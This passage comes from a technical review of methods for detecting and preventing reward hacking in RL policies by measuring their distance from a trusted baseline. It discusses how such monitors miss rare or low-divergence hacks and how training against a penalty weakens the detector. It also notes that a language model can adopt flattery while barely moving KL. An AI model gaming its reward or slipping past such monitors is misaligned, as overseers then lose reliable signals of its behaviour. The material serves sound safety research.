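F-1 gives no credit for correctly passing an acceptable policy. When most policies are problematic, a detector can therefore have a high F-1 without the low false positives and high true negatives that Pan and colleagues attribute to such detectors. In the bottleneck task, a detector can reach an F-1 of 0.900 only by flagging all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones. The AUROC for the same detectors implies that a stricter threshold would have caught seven of the nine with no false alarms. That threshold has an F-1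 of only 0.875, so the max F-1 comes from the looser one.

On the pandemic task, the range detector's F-1 of 0.923 means it caught all six problematic policies and wrongly flagged one acceptable policy. Together with the AUROC, this implies that the acceptable policy scored higher than five of the six problematic ones, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging it would have caught only one problematic policy. A designer would want to know what was unusual about the acceptable policy.

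Some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other. With seven problematic policies, no combination of flags produces an F-1 of 0.646 or 0.842; the nearest possible values are 0.636 and 0.833. In the misweighted merge, an AUROC of 81.0% means that four pairs of policies are misordered. Any such ordering has a threshold with an F-1 of at least 0.857, but the published value is 0.824. The two means may therefore have done slightly better than flagging everything in that merge. These discrepancies are small and may be misprints or come from different calculation methods.

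If 0.842 should be 0.833, only one ordering of the policies fits both that value and the range detector's AUROC of 71.4% on the speed proxy. Five of the seven problematic policies would score higher than all 16 acceptable ones, and the other two would score lower than all of them. The detector would then recognize the first five very well, but no threshold would let it catch the other two without also flagging every acceptable policy.

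### Occupancy distances against action distances

The first version of *Correlated Proxies* directly tests whether occupancy distances detect reward hacking better than action distances do. Laidlaw and colleagues divided each training run into ten segments and measured the KL divergence from the baseline for both occupancies and actions. They counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward than the baseline but a lower true reward.

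| Environment | AUROC, occupancy distance | AUROC, action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 100% | 89% |
| Traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Glucose | 99% | 79% |
| Pandemic | 94% | 82% |

Occupancy distance did better than action distance in all four environments. The largest gap was in the glucose simulator, where action distance put about 21% of pairs in the wrong order and occupancy distance about 1%. This fits the earlier point about small reductions in insulin adding up. In traffic, action distance was already nearly perfect, so occupancy distance could improve on it only slightly.

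The comparison between the two distances is fair because both were tested on the same segments and labels. The high absolute figures warrant more caution. Ten segments of one training run are much more alike than ten separately trained policies, so there are fewer independent cases than segments.

It would be a mistake to set these figures beside Pan and colleagues' and conclude that detectors had improved. Action distance achieved 98% in this traffic experiment and between 52.7% and 71.4% on Polynomaly's merge task, although both used average speed as the proxy. The detectors were similar, but the tests differed in several ways:

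| | Polynomaly | Laidlaw and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector scores | Separate policies with networks of different sizes | Segments of training runs |
| What counts as misbehaviour | Low true reward relative to other policies in the task | Higher proxy reward and lower true reward than the baseline |
| Traffic baseline | Small network trained by reinforcement learning | Clone of the human-driver model |
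| Action distance | Jensen–Shannon or squared Hellinger | KL divergence |
| Borderline cases | One researcher removed them | The definition gives every segment a label |

The most important difference is probably where training started. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, Laidlaw and colleagues initialized each policy as a copy of the baseline, so its distance from the baseline started at zero and grew during training. If hacking begins later in the run, almost any measure of how far the policy has moved will separate early segments from late ones. Polynomaly policies were not initialized from the baseline. Two networks of different sizes can learn to drive equally well and still choose noticeably different accelerations, so even acceptable policies may be far from the baseline.

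Laidlaw and colleagues also chose network sizes and training settings that made hacking occur consistently, to test whether their methods could prevent it. The hacks were severe, with a true reward in traffic about 25 times as bad as the baseline's. Failures this large are easier to detect than the more varied ones in Polynomaly.

The more realistic test depends on how the designer works. Many developers start training from an existing policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, and want to know when to stop. A designer who receives a finished controller from a supplier, with a different network and an unknown history, is in a situation closer to the one Polynomaly tests.

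The later version of *Correlated Proxies* does not include the detection test. It focuses on preventing reward hacking during training and replaces KL with chi-squared divergence as the preferred measure. The earlier detection results therefore have no follow-up, and there is no detection result for chi-squared divergence, though the omission doesn't suggest that the earlier results were wrong.

No one seems to have reported new detector scores on Polynomaly since 2022. Later researchers have used Pan and colleagues' simulators and proxies, but not their labelled policies. An obvious experiment would be to run an occupancy detector on the same 74 policies. Pan and colleagues released their data, so the main extra work would be collecting rollouts of each baseline and training a discriminator for each comparison. Until someone does this, the claim that occupancy detectors are more accurate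 depends on one set of training runs in four environments.

### When misbehaviour is rare

Just over half of Polynomaly's policies are problematic. A designer with a careful training process might expect a much smaller share, in which case any given flag would be more likely to be a false alarm, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose 1% of policies misbehave, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 policies, 100 misbehave and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 acceptable policies. Only about 7% of the flags (80 of 1,070) are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions.

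| Share of policies that misbehave | Flags per 10,000 policies | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged policies that misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (as in Polynomaly) | 4,570 | 89% | 19% |
| 10% | 1,700 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 1,070 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,007 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

An 80% detection rate with 10% false alarms is also fairly optimistic. A detector at that level would normally have an AUROC of at least 85%, and only three of the 15 results on Polynomaly are that high.

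The value of a flag that is right 7% of the time depends on how people respond to it. If experts have to inspect every flagged policy, they will look at about 13 for each one that misbehaves, and may stop taking the alarms seriously. If the designer discards flagged policies and keeps the baseline, the same detector could be well worth using. In traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues found gains of about 1,350 points and losses of about 55,000, so discarding a flagged policy there is worthwhile if more than about 2.4% of flags are right.

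Misbehaving policies may not be rare. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained on a hackable proxy without any safeguard, the policy typically hacked it in all four environments. A designer who suspects the proxy should therefore treat a flag as strong evidence of misbehavior. The greater concern is then the policies that pass, because at Polynomaly's proportions nearly a fifth of them would be bad (last column of the table).

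If 1% of policies misbehave and a detector catches 80% of them, it must wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of acceptable policies for at least half of its flags to be right. Polynomaly, with only 36 acceptable policies, is too small to show that any detector meets this limit. Even if a detector flagged none of the 36, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below 1% at the same confidence would require testing it on 299 acceptable policies with no false alarms.

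### Choosing a threshold without labels

Neither study tests a threshold fixed in advance. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and max F-1 is the F-1 score at the best threshold, which is found using the labels. A designer who can't measure the true reward needs another way to decide which scores are too high.

A detector can be set to flag a fixed share of policies. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a set of detectors for reward hacking, one of which looks for tampering with the reward signal. This detector summarizes the rewards in ten numbers, including their mean, their variance and the count of sudden jumps. It scores these with an Isolation Forest, a method that gives high scores to cases that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. It flags cases that score above the 90th percentile of the training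 data, which matches an assumption that 10% of the cases are abnormal.

Assuming a rate of misbehaviour in advance removes the need for labels, but the designer has to know roughly how common misbehaviour is, which is often what the detector was supposed to find out. If the assumed rate is 10%, the detector flags about one case in ten on data like the training data, whatever the cases contain. Every flag is then a false alarm if no cases are bad, and the detector misses at least two-thirds of the bad cases if 30% are bad.

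A designer who has several policies known to be acceptable can control false alarms by flagging only new policies that score higher than all of them. If a new policy is acceptable and comes from the same source as the n known ones, the chance of wrongly flagging it is 1/(n + 1). That chance is 25% with three known policies, as in the bottleneck task, and about 6% with 16, as in the merge task that uses average speed. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 policies.

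The known policies must come from the same source as the new policy, which is a serious restriction. If the known policies are small networks and the new one is large, its score may be higher for reasons unrelated to its quality. Checking 99 policies also takes 99 times as much human effort as checking one baseline.

Retraining the baseline with different random seeds takes fewer resources. The distances between the resulting policies show how much harmless variation to expect from training alone. This works best when the baseline is a network trained by reinforcement learning, as in Polynomaly. For a clone of human drivers, retraining measures only how much the cloning process varies, not how much competent drivers differ.

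The bound on occupancy distance lets the designer set a threshold with a guarantee instead of an estimate. For rewards between 0 and 1, that threshold is twice the largest acceptable loss. But because it is based only on the worst case, however unlikely, it will probably flag most policies that differ enough from the baseline to be worth having.

Even a low threshold can miss misbehavior when the score is an average over actions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this objection to KL monitoring of language models, where a policy can, for example, adopt a flattering tone while barely increasing the total divergence. A threshold low enough to catch such a change would also flag many policies that had changed for good reasons. A threshold based on repeated training has a similar drawback because it reflects how much policies vary when nobody is trying to improve them.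 Any policy that beats the baseline by acting differently is likely to exceed that threshold.

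## Whether deviating from the baseline means misbehaving

Every detector described so far produces a distance between two policies. To conclude from a large distance that the new policy is misbehaving, and from a small one that it isn't, a designer has to accept three premises:

1. The baseline's behaviour is acceptable.
2. Misbehaving policies differ from the baseline by an amount the detector can measure.
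3. Acceptable policies differ from it by less.

None of the 15 Polynomaly results reached 100%, so on every task, each detector scored at least one acceptable policy as high as or higher than a problematic one. At least one premise therefore fails even in simulators, and the fix depends on which premise it is.

### What people have verified

People approve a policy after checking particular outcomes in particular situations, and their approval covers only what they checked. For example, someone who approved a driving policy based on its commute times may never have measured its fuel use.

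A policy can look faultless in every situation people have watched and still have learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on CoinRun, a video game where the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the policy reached it competently. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the policy generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

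A person could have watched this policy play a thousand ordinary levels and approved it, because running to the right and fetching the coin look the same there. Suppose it became the baseline, and a designer then trained a new policy that does fetch the coin. The distance between the two policies would be close to zero on ordinary levels. The detector would flag the new policy on levels where the coin has been moved, even though it does what the designers want. It would not flag another policy with the baseline's fault on either kind of level.

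In this case, a few unusual levels would have exposed the fault. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels also greatly reduced the problem. But it is hard to know what to vary. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach cheese in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. Varying the cheese's position near the corner during training did not fix this until the region was quite large. They trained another policy to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nobody could have told from the training mazes whether it was following colour or shape, so a checker would have had to think of testing the two separately.

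A baseline may also have the fault that the detector is meant to catch. Pan and colleagues chose small networks because these had not exploited the proxy, but a small network may be unable to find the exploit. A designer who picked a slightly larger one could get a baseline that stops the car on the ramp. Other policies that stop the car would then look normal, and a policy that merges would look anomalous.

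Even a sound baseline can become unacceptable when conditions change. Suppose a government strategy waits to impose restrictions until hospitals begin to fill, and 12 people are in critical condition at the peak. Under Kompella and colleagues' reward, with the default 10 beds, the health penalty for that day is 0.08. If the hospital loses half its beds, the penalty for the same 12 patients rises to 0.56, more than five times the penalty for the strictest lockdown. The strategy still does exactly what people approved, but a new policy that correctly restricts earlier to protect the smaller hospital would get a high anomaly score.

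### Approving the original does not approve the clone

When the baseline is a clone, people may have verified only the controller or the drivers it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a new policy can be infinitely far from the original in KL divergence even when it is close to the clone and the clone is close to the original.

For instance, suppose an insulin controller never gives a particular dangerous dose, but its clone gives it with probability 0.005 at each decision. The KL divergence of the controller from the clone is only 0.005 nats, so the clone looks like a good imitation. A new policy identical to the clone is at distance zero from it, but the new policy's KL divergence from the controller is infinite because it sometimes gives a dose that the controller never gives. Over a day's 288 decisions, the new policy has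 a 76% chance of giving the dangerous dose at least once.

Polynomaly's distances are always finite, but they would not reveal the danger either. The squared Hellinger distance between the new policy and the original controller is about 0.0025, which is easy to overlook. A designer with a cloned baseline therefore has to test the clone itself for long enough to observe its rare behavior.

More data would make the clone more accurate in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues argue that unfamiliar ones would remain a problem. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives more weight to simple ones. In a new kind of situation, it has to give some probability to actions the demonstrators would never take, because nothing it has seen rules them out. They prove in Theorem 1 that, after an unprecedented event, some policy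 earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. The limit is low when the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were.

The theorem applies to an imitator that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure precisely. They point to a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

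### Deviations too rare to see

With a sound baseline, the detector still has to find something to measure. If a deviation appears in a share p of rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that n rollouts contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to Polynomaly's 5 rollouts per policy in traffic and 32 in the pandemic simulator.

| Share of rollouts with the deviation | Absent from 5 rollouts | Absent from 32 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
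|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 3% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 72% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 2,995 |
| 0.008% | 99.96% | 99.7% | about 37,400 |

The last row matches a failure rate reported in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), where a saved copy of a language model failed in 8 of 100,000 rollouts.

The same formula gives the highest rate of misbehavior consistent with seeing none. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after n clean rollouts is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *REIN* (2026), a paper on helping language models recognize their unreliable answers, gives this limit as 8.94% for 32 samples. After five clean rollouts the limit is 45%, so the policy could still misbehave in more than two-fifths of its runs.

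Estimating how often a rare deviation occurs takes far more rollouts than seeing it once. *Safe Start* (2026), on decisions under extreme risk, notes that counting occurrences of a very improbable event in a sample will more likely than not give an estimate of zero. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), estimating a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% takes roughly 100 billion rollouts.

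A detector that reads action probabilities has a small advantage because it can register an unlikely action even if the policy never takes it during testing. How much this helps depends on why the deviation is rare. If the policy behaves oddly only after an unusual event, such as a highway crash, the probabilities look normal until a rollout contains that event. If the policy has a tiny chance of taking a harmful action at every step, the detector can read that chance in any state. But a 1% chance spread evenly over 200 steps gives a squared Hellinger distance of only about 0.000025 per step, even if the baseline never takes the action.

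The detector can also miss a deviation that occurs during its rollouts. Polynomaly samples only every tenth step in traffic, so the detector would need about 1,000 rollouts, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of sampling a three-step deviation that occurs in 1% of them. Averaging may then hide a deviation that was sampled. If the five-day difference from the earlier pandemic example occurs in only one rollout of 32, the mean squared distance falls to about 0.0001, while the range stays at 0.165.

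Whether a rare deviation counts as misbehaviour depends on how much harm it does. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic results, the baseline has a true reward of about −2,280, the policy trained on the true reward about −930, and the hacking policy about −57,380. A policy that drove like the one trained on the true reward in 99% of rollouts and hacked in the other 1% would average about −1,490. That is better than the baseline, so a detector that missed this policy would have made no mistake if reward hacking is defined as falling below the baseline's true reward. The hacking rollouts would still leave people stuck on the ramp. Missing a rare deviation matters most when a single occurrence does far more harm than a stopped car, as a fatal insulin dose would.

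Researchers have developed ways to study rare behaviour without brute force, mostly for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a given undesirable behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Researchers can also search for inputs that cause a failure, though *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding one failure does not establish how probable it is.

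Unlike comparing a policy with a baseline, these methods need a description of the behaviour to look for. A designer who uses a baseline but worries about rare deviations may have to give up some of that advantage by listing the worst possible failures.

### Better policies that look abnormal

Detectors also raise alarms about policies that have improved. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game with a shooting penalty, for example, the larger networks flew more skilfully and earned more true reward.

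If a small network had been the baseline, the larger ones would have differed from it in almost every respect. They chose different actions, and by surviving longer they probably reached stretches of river that the small network seldom reached. Polynomaly contains no Atari policies, so it provides no measured distances for this case, but a detector seems unlikely to have given these policies low scores.

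The same game contained a real exploit, the bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. The choice of distance can determine whether the skilful policy or the frozen one looks more abnormal. Suppose the baseline spends 1% of its time at the start. The frozen policy spends all its time there, while the skilful policy spends 40% of its time on stretches the baseline never reaches and divides the rest in the same proportions as the baseline.

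| Policy | Summed difference in occupancy from baseline | KL divergence of occupancy from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 1.98 | 4.6 nats |
| Skilful | 0.80 | Infinite |

The summed difference ranks the frozen policy as more abnormal than the skilful one. The KL divergence ranks the skilful policy as more abnormal because it visits states that the baseline never does, no matter how good those visits are. A discriminator would also tend to give its highest outputs in those states.

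In the pandemic simulator, the "misaligned" label is debatable. The larger network's early restrictions kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, and they count as misaligned only because Pan and colleagues included a political cost in the true reward.

Kompella and colleagues' reward has no term for political cost, so early restrictions could well be the better policy by that standard. The range of the squared Hellinger distance had an AUROC of 88.1% on this task, the best result in its row. Each policy's score would be the same under either standard, but if leaving out political cost reversed every label, the detector's AUROC would fall to 11.9%, far below chance.

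A stricter threshold can't solve this, because limiting how far a policy may move also limits how much it can improve. The occupancy bound applies in both directions, so a threshold that guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 also rules out any gain above 0.05. Action distances can be even less helpful. In the environment used in Proposition 3.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, the harmful policy is close to the baseline and the best policy is far from it.

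### The same distance under opposite rewards

A distance between policies can't show whether a change is good, because it is calculated without any reward. To see this, take any true reward R between 0 and 1 and replace it with 1 − R. The shares of time in a policy's occupancy measure add up to 1, so

J(π, 1 − R) = 1 − J(π, R)

If a policy beats the baseline by 0.3 under reward R, it falls short by 0.3 under 1 − R, but the action and occupancy distances between the policy and the baseline stay the same. Any rule that uses only these distances therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

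The two glucose experiments come close to reversing each other's rewards, though few designers would want a complete reversal. Pan and colleagues judged policies by cost and Laidlaw and colleagues judged them by health, so each group's true reward resembles the other's faulty proxy. Even within their own paper, Pan and colleagues list the glucose objective as minimizing health risk in their summary of the nine proxies, but take the side of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment in the text.

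Suppose a new policy gives 10 more units of insulin a day than the baseline, timed so that the patient has one fewer emergency visit for low blood sugar every two years. At Pan and colleagues' prices, the extra insulin costs $1,168 a year and the avoided visits save $675. The patient is healthier but pays about $490 a year more, so the new policy is better than the baseline if judged by health and worse if judged by cost.

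The insulin-saving policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' example raises the opposite problem. It is reward hacking by their true reward, but it might do well on cost as Pan and colleagues calculate it. The emergency visits that Pan and colleagues price are for low blood sugar, while too little insulin causes high blood sugar.

Few doctors would hesitate between these two treatments, and most would probably consider Laidlaw and colleagues' true reward the more sensible choice. But they would be relying on their knowledge of diabetes and of what patients want, which a comparison with the baseline doesn't include.

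### A flag as a reason for human review

Defenders of these detectors can reply that nobody has to treat a flag as proof of misbehavior. Pan and colleagues say only that a large distance between the two policies' actions indicates "a possible case of reward hacking". Burnt toast can also set off a smoke alarm, but people still install smoke alarms because someone can check whether there is a fire.

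This is a good reply because reviewing a few rollouts is much easier than measuring the true reward throughout training. Training may involve millions of steps, too many for anyone to judge, but a person shown the stopped car on the ramp would need only a few minutes to see what is wrong. The reviewer can also use the detector to decide where to look first, starting with the sampled steps that have the largest action distances or the states with the highest discriminator outputs.

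A detector can save a lot of effort without being very accurate. Suppose that 10 policies out of 100 misbehave and reviewers have time to inspect 10. If they chose at random, they would find one misbehaving policy on average. A detector that catches 80% of the misbehaving policies and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 17, eight of them correctly. If reviewers inspected 10 of those 17 at random, they would find between four and five misbehaving policies on average. The gain shrinks in absolute terms when misbehaviour is rare, since most flags are then false alarms, but reviewers still find more than they would without the detector.

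Human review works well for acceptable policies that look abnormal. A reviewer who watched the larger Atari networks would see planes flying further and scoring more, and could approve them. The same reviewer could approve the policy that fetches the moved coin, and might discover that the baseline doesn't fetch it. The reviewer has to judge the new policy by its results, because treating the baseline as the correct answer would repeat the detector's mistake.

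Reviewers will still disagree about some flags. An epidemiologist and a mayor could agree on every fact about a simulated outbreak but disagree about whether restricting people early was worth the political damage. The designers have to settle such questions themselves, preferably before the review, by deciding which outcomes count and how much.

The reply is much weaker for unflagged policies, because nothing prompts anyone to inspect them. These include policies that share the baseline's fault and policies whose deviations are too rare to appear in the rollouts. In the example above, 2 of the 83 unflagged policies misbehave. Reviewers who inspected 10 of the 83 at random would have a 23% chance of picking at least one of the two, and would then have to notice what was wrong with it. They would probably do better to test both the baseline and the new policy in deliberately unusual situations,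 as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

Cohen and colleagues propose involving people earlier, by using a different baseline: an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the demonstrators would do, instead of spreading its guesses over many actions. People would then judge what to do in unfamiliar situations, where their original approval of the baseline gives no guidance. They show that this would, in theory, avoid the problem they identified. But the imitator is impossible to compute exactly, and they say researchers don't yet have the tools to test the proposal in practice.

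## What happens when a policy is trained to stay near the baseline

A designer who can measure the distance between a policy and the baseline doesn't have to wait until training is over to use it. Subtracting the distance from the proxy return during training favours policies that raise the proxy without moving far from behaviour people have checked. Training then maximizes

J(π, R̃) − λ × D(π, π_base)

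where D is the distance and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training on the proxy. As λ grows, it takes a larger gain in proxy reward to make up for the same distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), uses the distance between occupancy measures. In each round of training, they retrain the discriminator on new rollouts of the current policy and the baseline. They then use its output to compute a penalty, subtract that penalty from the proxy reward at each step, and update the policy on the altered rewards.

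If D is the KL divergence, the penalty at each step is λ times the discriminator's output. Visiting a pair three times as often as the baseline does reduces the policy's reward by about 1.1λ at each visit, and visiting a pair a third as often increases it by about 1.1λ.

Once training works to lower a detector's score, a low score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour, as Pan and colleagues warned.

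### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Staying near the baseline helps only if the proxy is informative there. In Definition 4.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, a proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if

E_base[ (R̃ − J(π_base, R̃))/σ_R̃ × (R − J(π_base, R))/σ_R ] = r, with r > 0

The average is over the baseline's occupancy measure, and σ_R̃ and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the same measure. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on the states and actions that the baseline visits.

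Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains over the baseline:

(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R))/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃))/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

- The left side is the gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward.
- The first term in the square brackets is the gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the baseline spends very little.
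- The factor 1 − r² sets how heavily the distance counts. It is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and close to 1 for a weak one.
- Dividing by r converts the remaining proxy gain into true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy return rises by 0.4 standard deviations and χ² is 0.25. The distance term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the true return rises by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If the policy moved further from the baseline for the same proxy gain, raising χ² to 1, the lower bound would be (0.4 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.25 standard deviations, and the policy could be worse than the baseline.

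The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward over the baseline's behaviour and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

The same inequality limits the standardized proxy gain to √χ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain is a large enough fraction of this limit. The required fraction is 60% for a correlation of 0.8 and 95% for a correlation of 0.3.

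The theorem applies only if the baseline also visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits, a condition that matters a great deal for reward hacking. If human-like drivers never stop on a ramp for ten minutes, the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does. The exact penalty for such a policy would be infinite and would rule it out. In practice, the discriminator's estimate is finite and Laidlaw and colleagues cap its effect on the reward, so a large enough proxy gain could outweigh the penalty.

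The condition also excludes good policies. If improving on the baseline requires doing something the baseline never does, the guarantee can't help a designer find that improvement. Even when a policy uses only states and actions found in the baseline, the guarantee may be too pessimistic to be useful. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the baseline on both rewards, yet the guaranteed gain never rises above zero. A designer relying on the guarantee there would be safe but would have no reason to prefer any new policy to the baseline.

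Penalizing action distances gives no comparable guarantee, because small differences can add up over many steps. Theorem A.5 of Laidlaw and colleagues shows that, for almost any such penalty, there is an environment in which a policy scores better than the baseline on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The theorem uses the chi-squared divergence rather than KL divergence, the more familiar penalty. The choice matters if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. It proves that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline, while gaining almost no true reward.

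Suppose that under the baseline, the proxy overstates the true reward by at least t with probability 1/t³. An error of at least a million then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy that makes this error with probability 0.0001 gains 100 in average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.003 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, not with the ratio itself. If the probability of an error fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of nearly 100 nats.

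Unlike the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence has no logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 10¹⁰, and its square root, about 100,000, far exceeds the gain of 100. A penalty on √χ² can therefore prevent this kind of hack where a KL penalty would not, provided that the proxy's variance under the baseline is finite.

Heavy tails are less of a concern when the proxy has a natural ceiling. Average speed on a highway can't rise without limit, so the reward from exploiting it is limited too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best chi-squared and KL penalties on occupancy gave fairly similar results in traffic, glucose and the pandemic. The chi-squared penalty did clearly better only in the tomato garden, with a true reward of 9.17 compared with 7.62 for KL.

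### Results of training with a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with penalties on actions and on occupancy, using many weights and five random seeds for each. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight, using whichever of KL and chi-squared did better. The occupancy results also use the better of two versions, comparing states or state-action pairs.

| Environment | Baseline | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Training on the true reward |
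|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.5 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With a well-chosen weight, the occupancy penalty turned severe reward hacking into an improvement on the baseline in all four environments. In traffic and glucose, the policy made more than 80% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulator, it made only about 21%. (In the tomato garden, it did better than training on the true reward, so the last column shows what one training procedure achieved and is not an upper limit.)

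Action penalties also prevented hacking, but they did not improve on the baseline in the glucose or pandemic environments. Performance was slightly below the baseline in glucose, and in the pandemic it differed from the baseline by less than the variation between seeds. In traffic, the best action penalty did almost as well as the best occupancy penalty. This matches the detection results, where action distance was nearly perfect in traffic and much weaker in glucose.

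The comparison slightly favours occupancy, because its best result is the best of about 40 settings, while the best action result is the best of about 20. That could matter for the small gap in traffic, but it can't explain the gap in glucose.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested early stopping, in which the designer trains on the proxy without a penalty and keeps the best policy reached during training. They used the true reward to choose that policy, which favors early stopping as much as possible. Early stopping did worse than the occupancy penalty everywhere except in the pandemic simulator, where it scored −9.18. In the glucose simulator, it scored −78.3, below the baseline.

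The paper also tests training a policy to move away from a known hacking policy, for cases where no baseline exists. In traffic, this gave a true reward of −1.07, better than any of the paper's policies trained to stay near the baseline. The paper reports that the method avoided reward hacking in all four environments when it compared occupancies. But with state-action pairs, the median true reward was below the baseline's in the three environments other than traffic, so these policies still fail the test in Definition 4.2.

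### Choosing the weight without the true reward

The best weights in these experiments are the ones that gave the highest true reward, which a real designer can't measure. In traffic, a small mistake would have been very costly. These are the results for the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs:

| Weight, relative to the best | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation over five seeds |
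|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| One half | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| Best | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 times | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 5 times | −1.85 | 0.29 |

At half the best penalty weight, the median looks fine, but the large standard deviation suggests that about two of the five policies hacked the proxy. A designer who trained only one policy could easily have got one of those. In traffic, a penalty that is too strong is much safer than one that is too weak, since even five times the best weight left the policy better than the baseline.

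In the glucose environment, too strong a penalty was also harmful. A policy trained with five times the best weight scored −113.3, well below the baseline's −72.6. A heavy penalty should in principle return the policy to the baseline, so the lower score presumably comes from errors in the estimated penalty, which matter more as its weight increases.

The 2024 version of the paper offers a way to choose the weight without knowing the true reward. The designer trains policies with a series of increasing weights, measures each policy's distance from the baseline, and picks the weight at which the distance drops most from the next smaller weight. The idea is that a sudden drop marks the point where training stops finding the hack.

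With KL penalties on state-action pairs, this rule chose the best weight in traffic and came close in the pandemic simulator, with a true reward of −11.88 compared with −11.73 for the best weight. In the tomato garden, the rule's choice scored 6.84 and the best weight scored 7.32. But in glucose, the rule's choice scored −181.7, about two and a half times as bad as the baseline, while the best weight scored −48.9. The paper's claim that the rule achieves close to the best true reward is therefore too strong. With action penalties, the rule's choice did worse than the baseline in all four environments.

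The glucose failure probably happened because the policy moved away from the hack gradually, so no single change marked the right place to stop. Five successive weights gave median true rewards of −364, −182, −101, −62 and −49. In traffic, a single increase in the weight raised the median from −53.4 to −1.25.

Theorem 5.1 suggests another choice, λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²) for a penalty on √χ². A designer can calculate σ_R̃ from the baseline's rollouts and the proxy. Finding r requires true rewards, but only for the baseline's behaviour, so people could estimate r by judging a sample of baseline rollouts. That is far easier than judging every policy during training, but it only works if people can assign a true reward to individual steps.

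Encouragingly, in all four environments the best chi-squared weight was 0.2 times the value of σ_R̃ that Laidlaw and colleagues list. According to the theorem, this weight is right for a correlation of about 0.98, so a designer with a weaker proxy would normally choose a larger one. Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and neighbouring weights in the tests differed by a factor of at least two. The choice between states and state-action pairs also depended on the true reward.

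### Planning for the worst true reward

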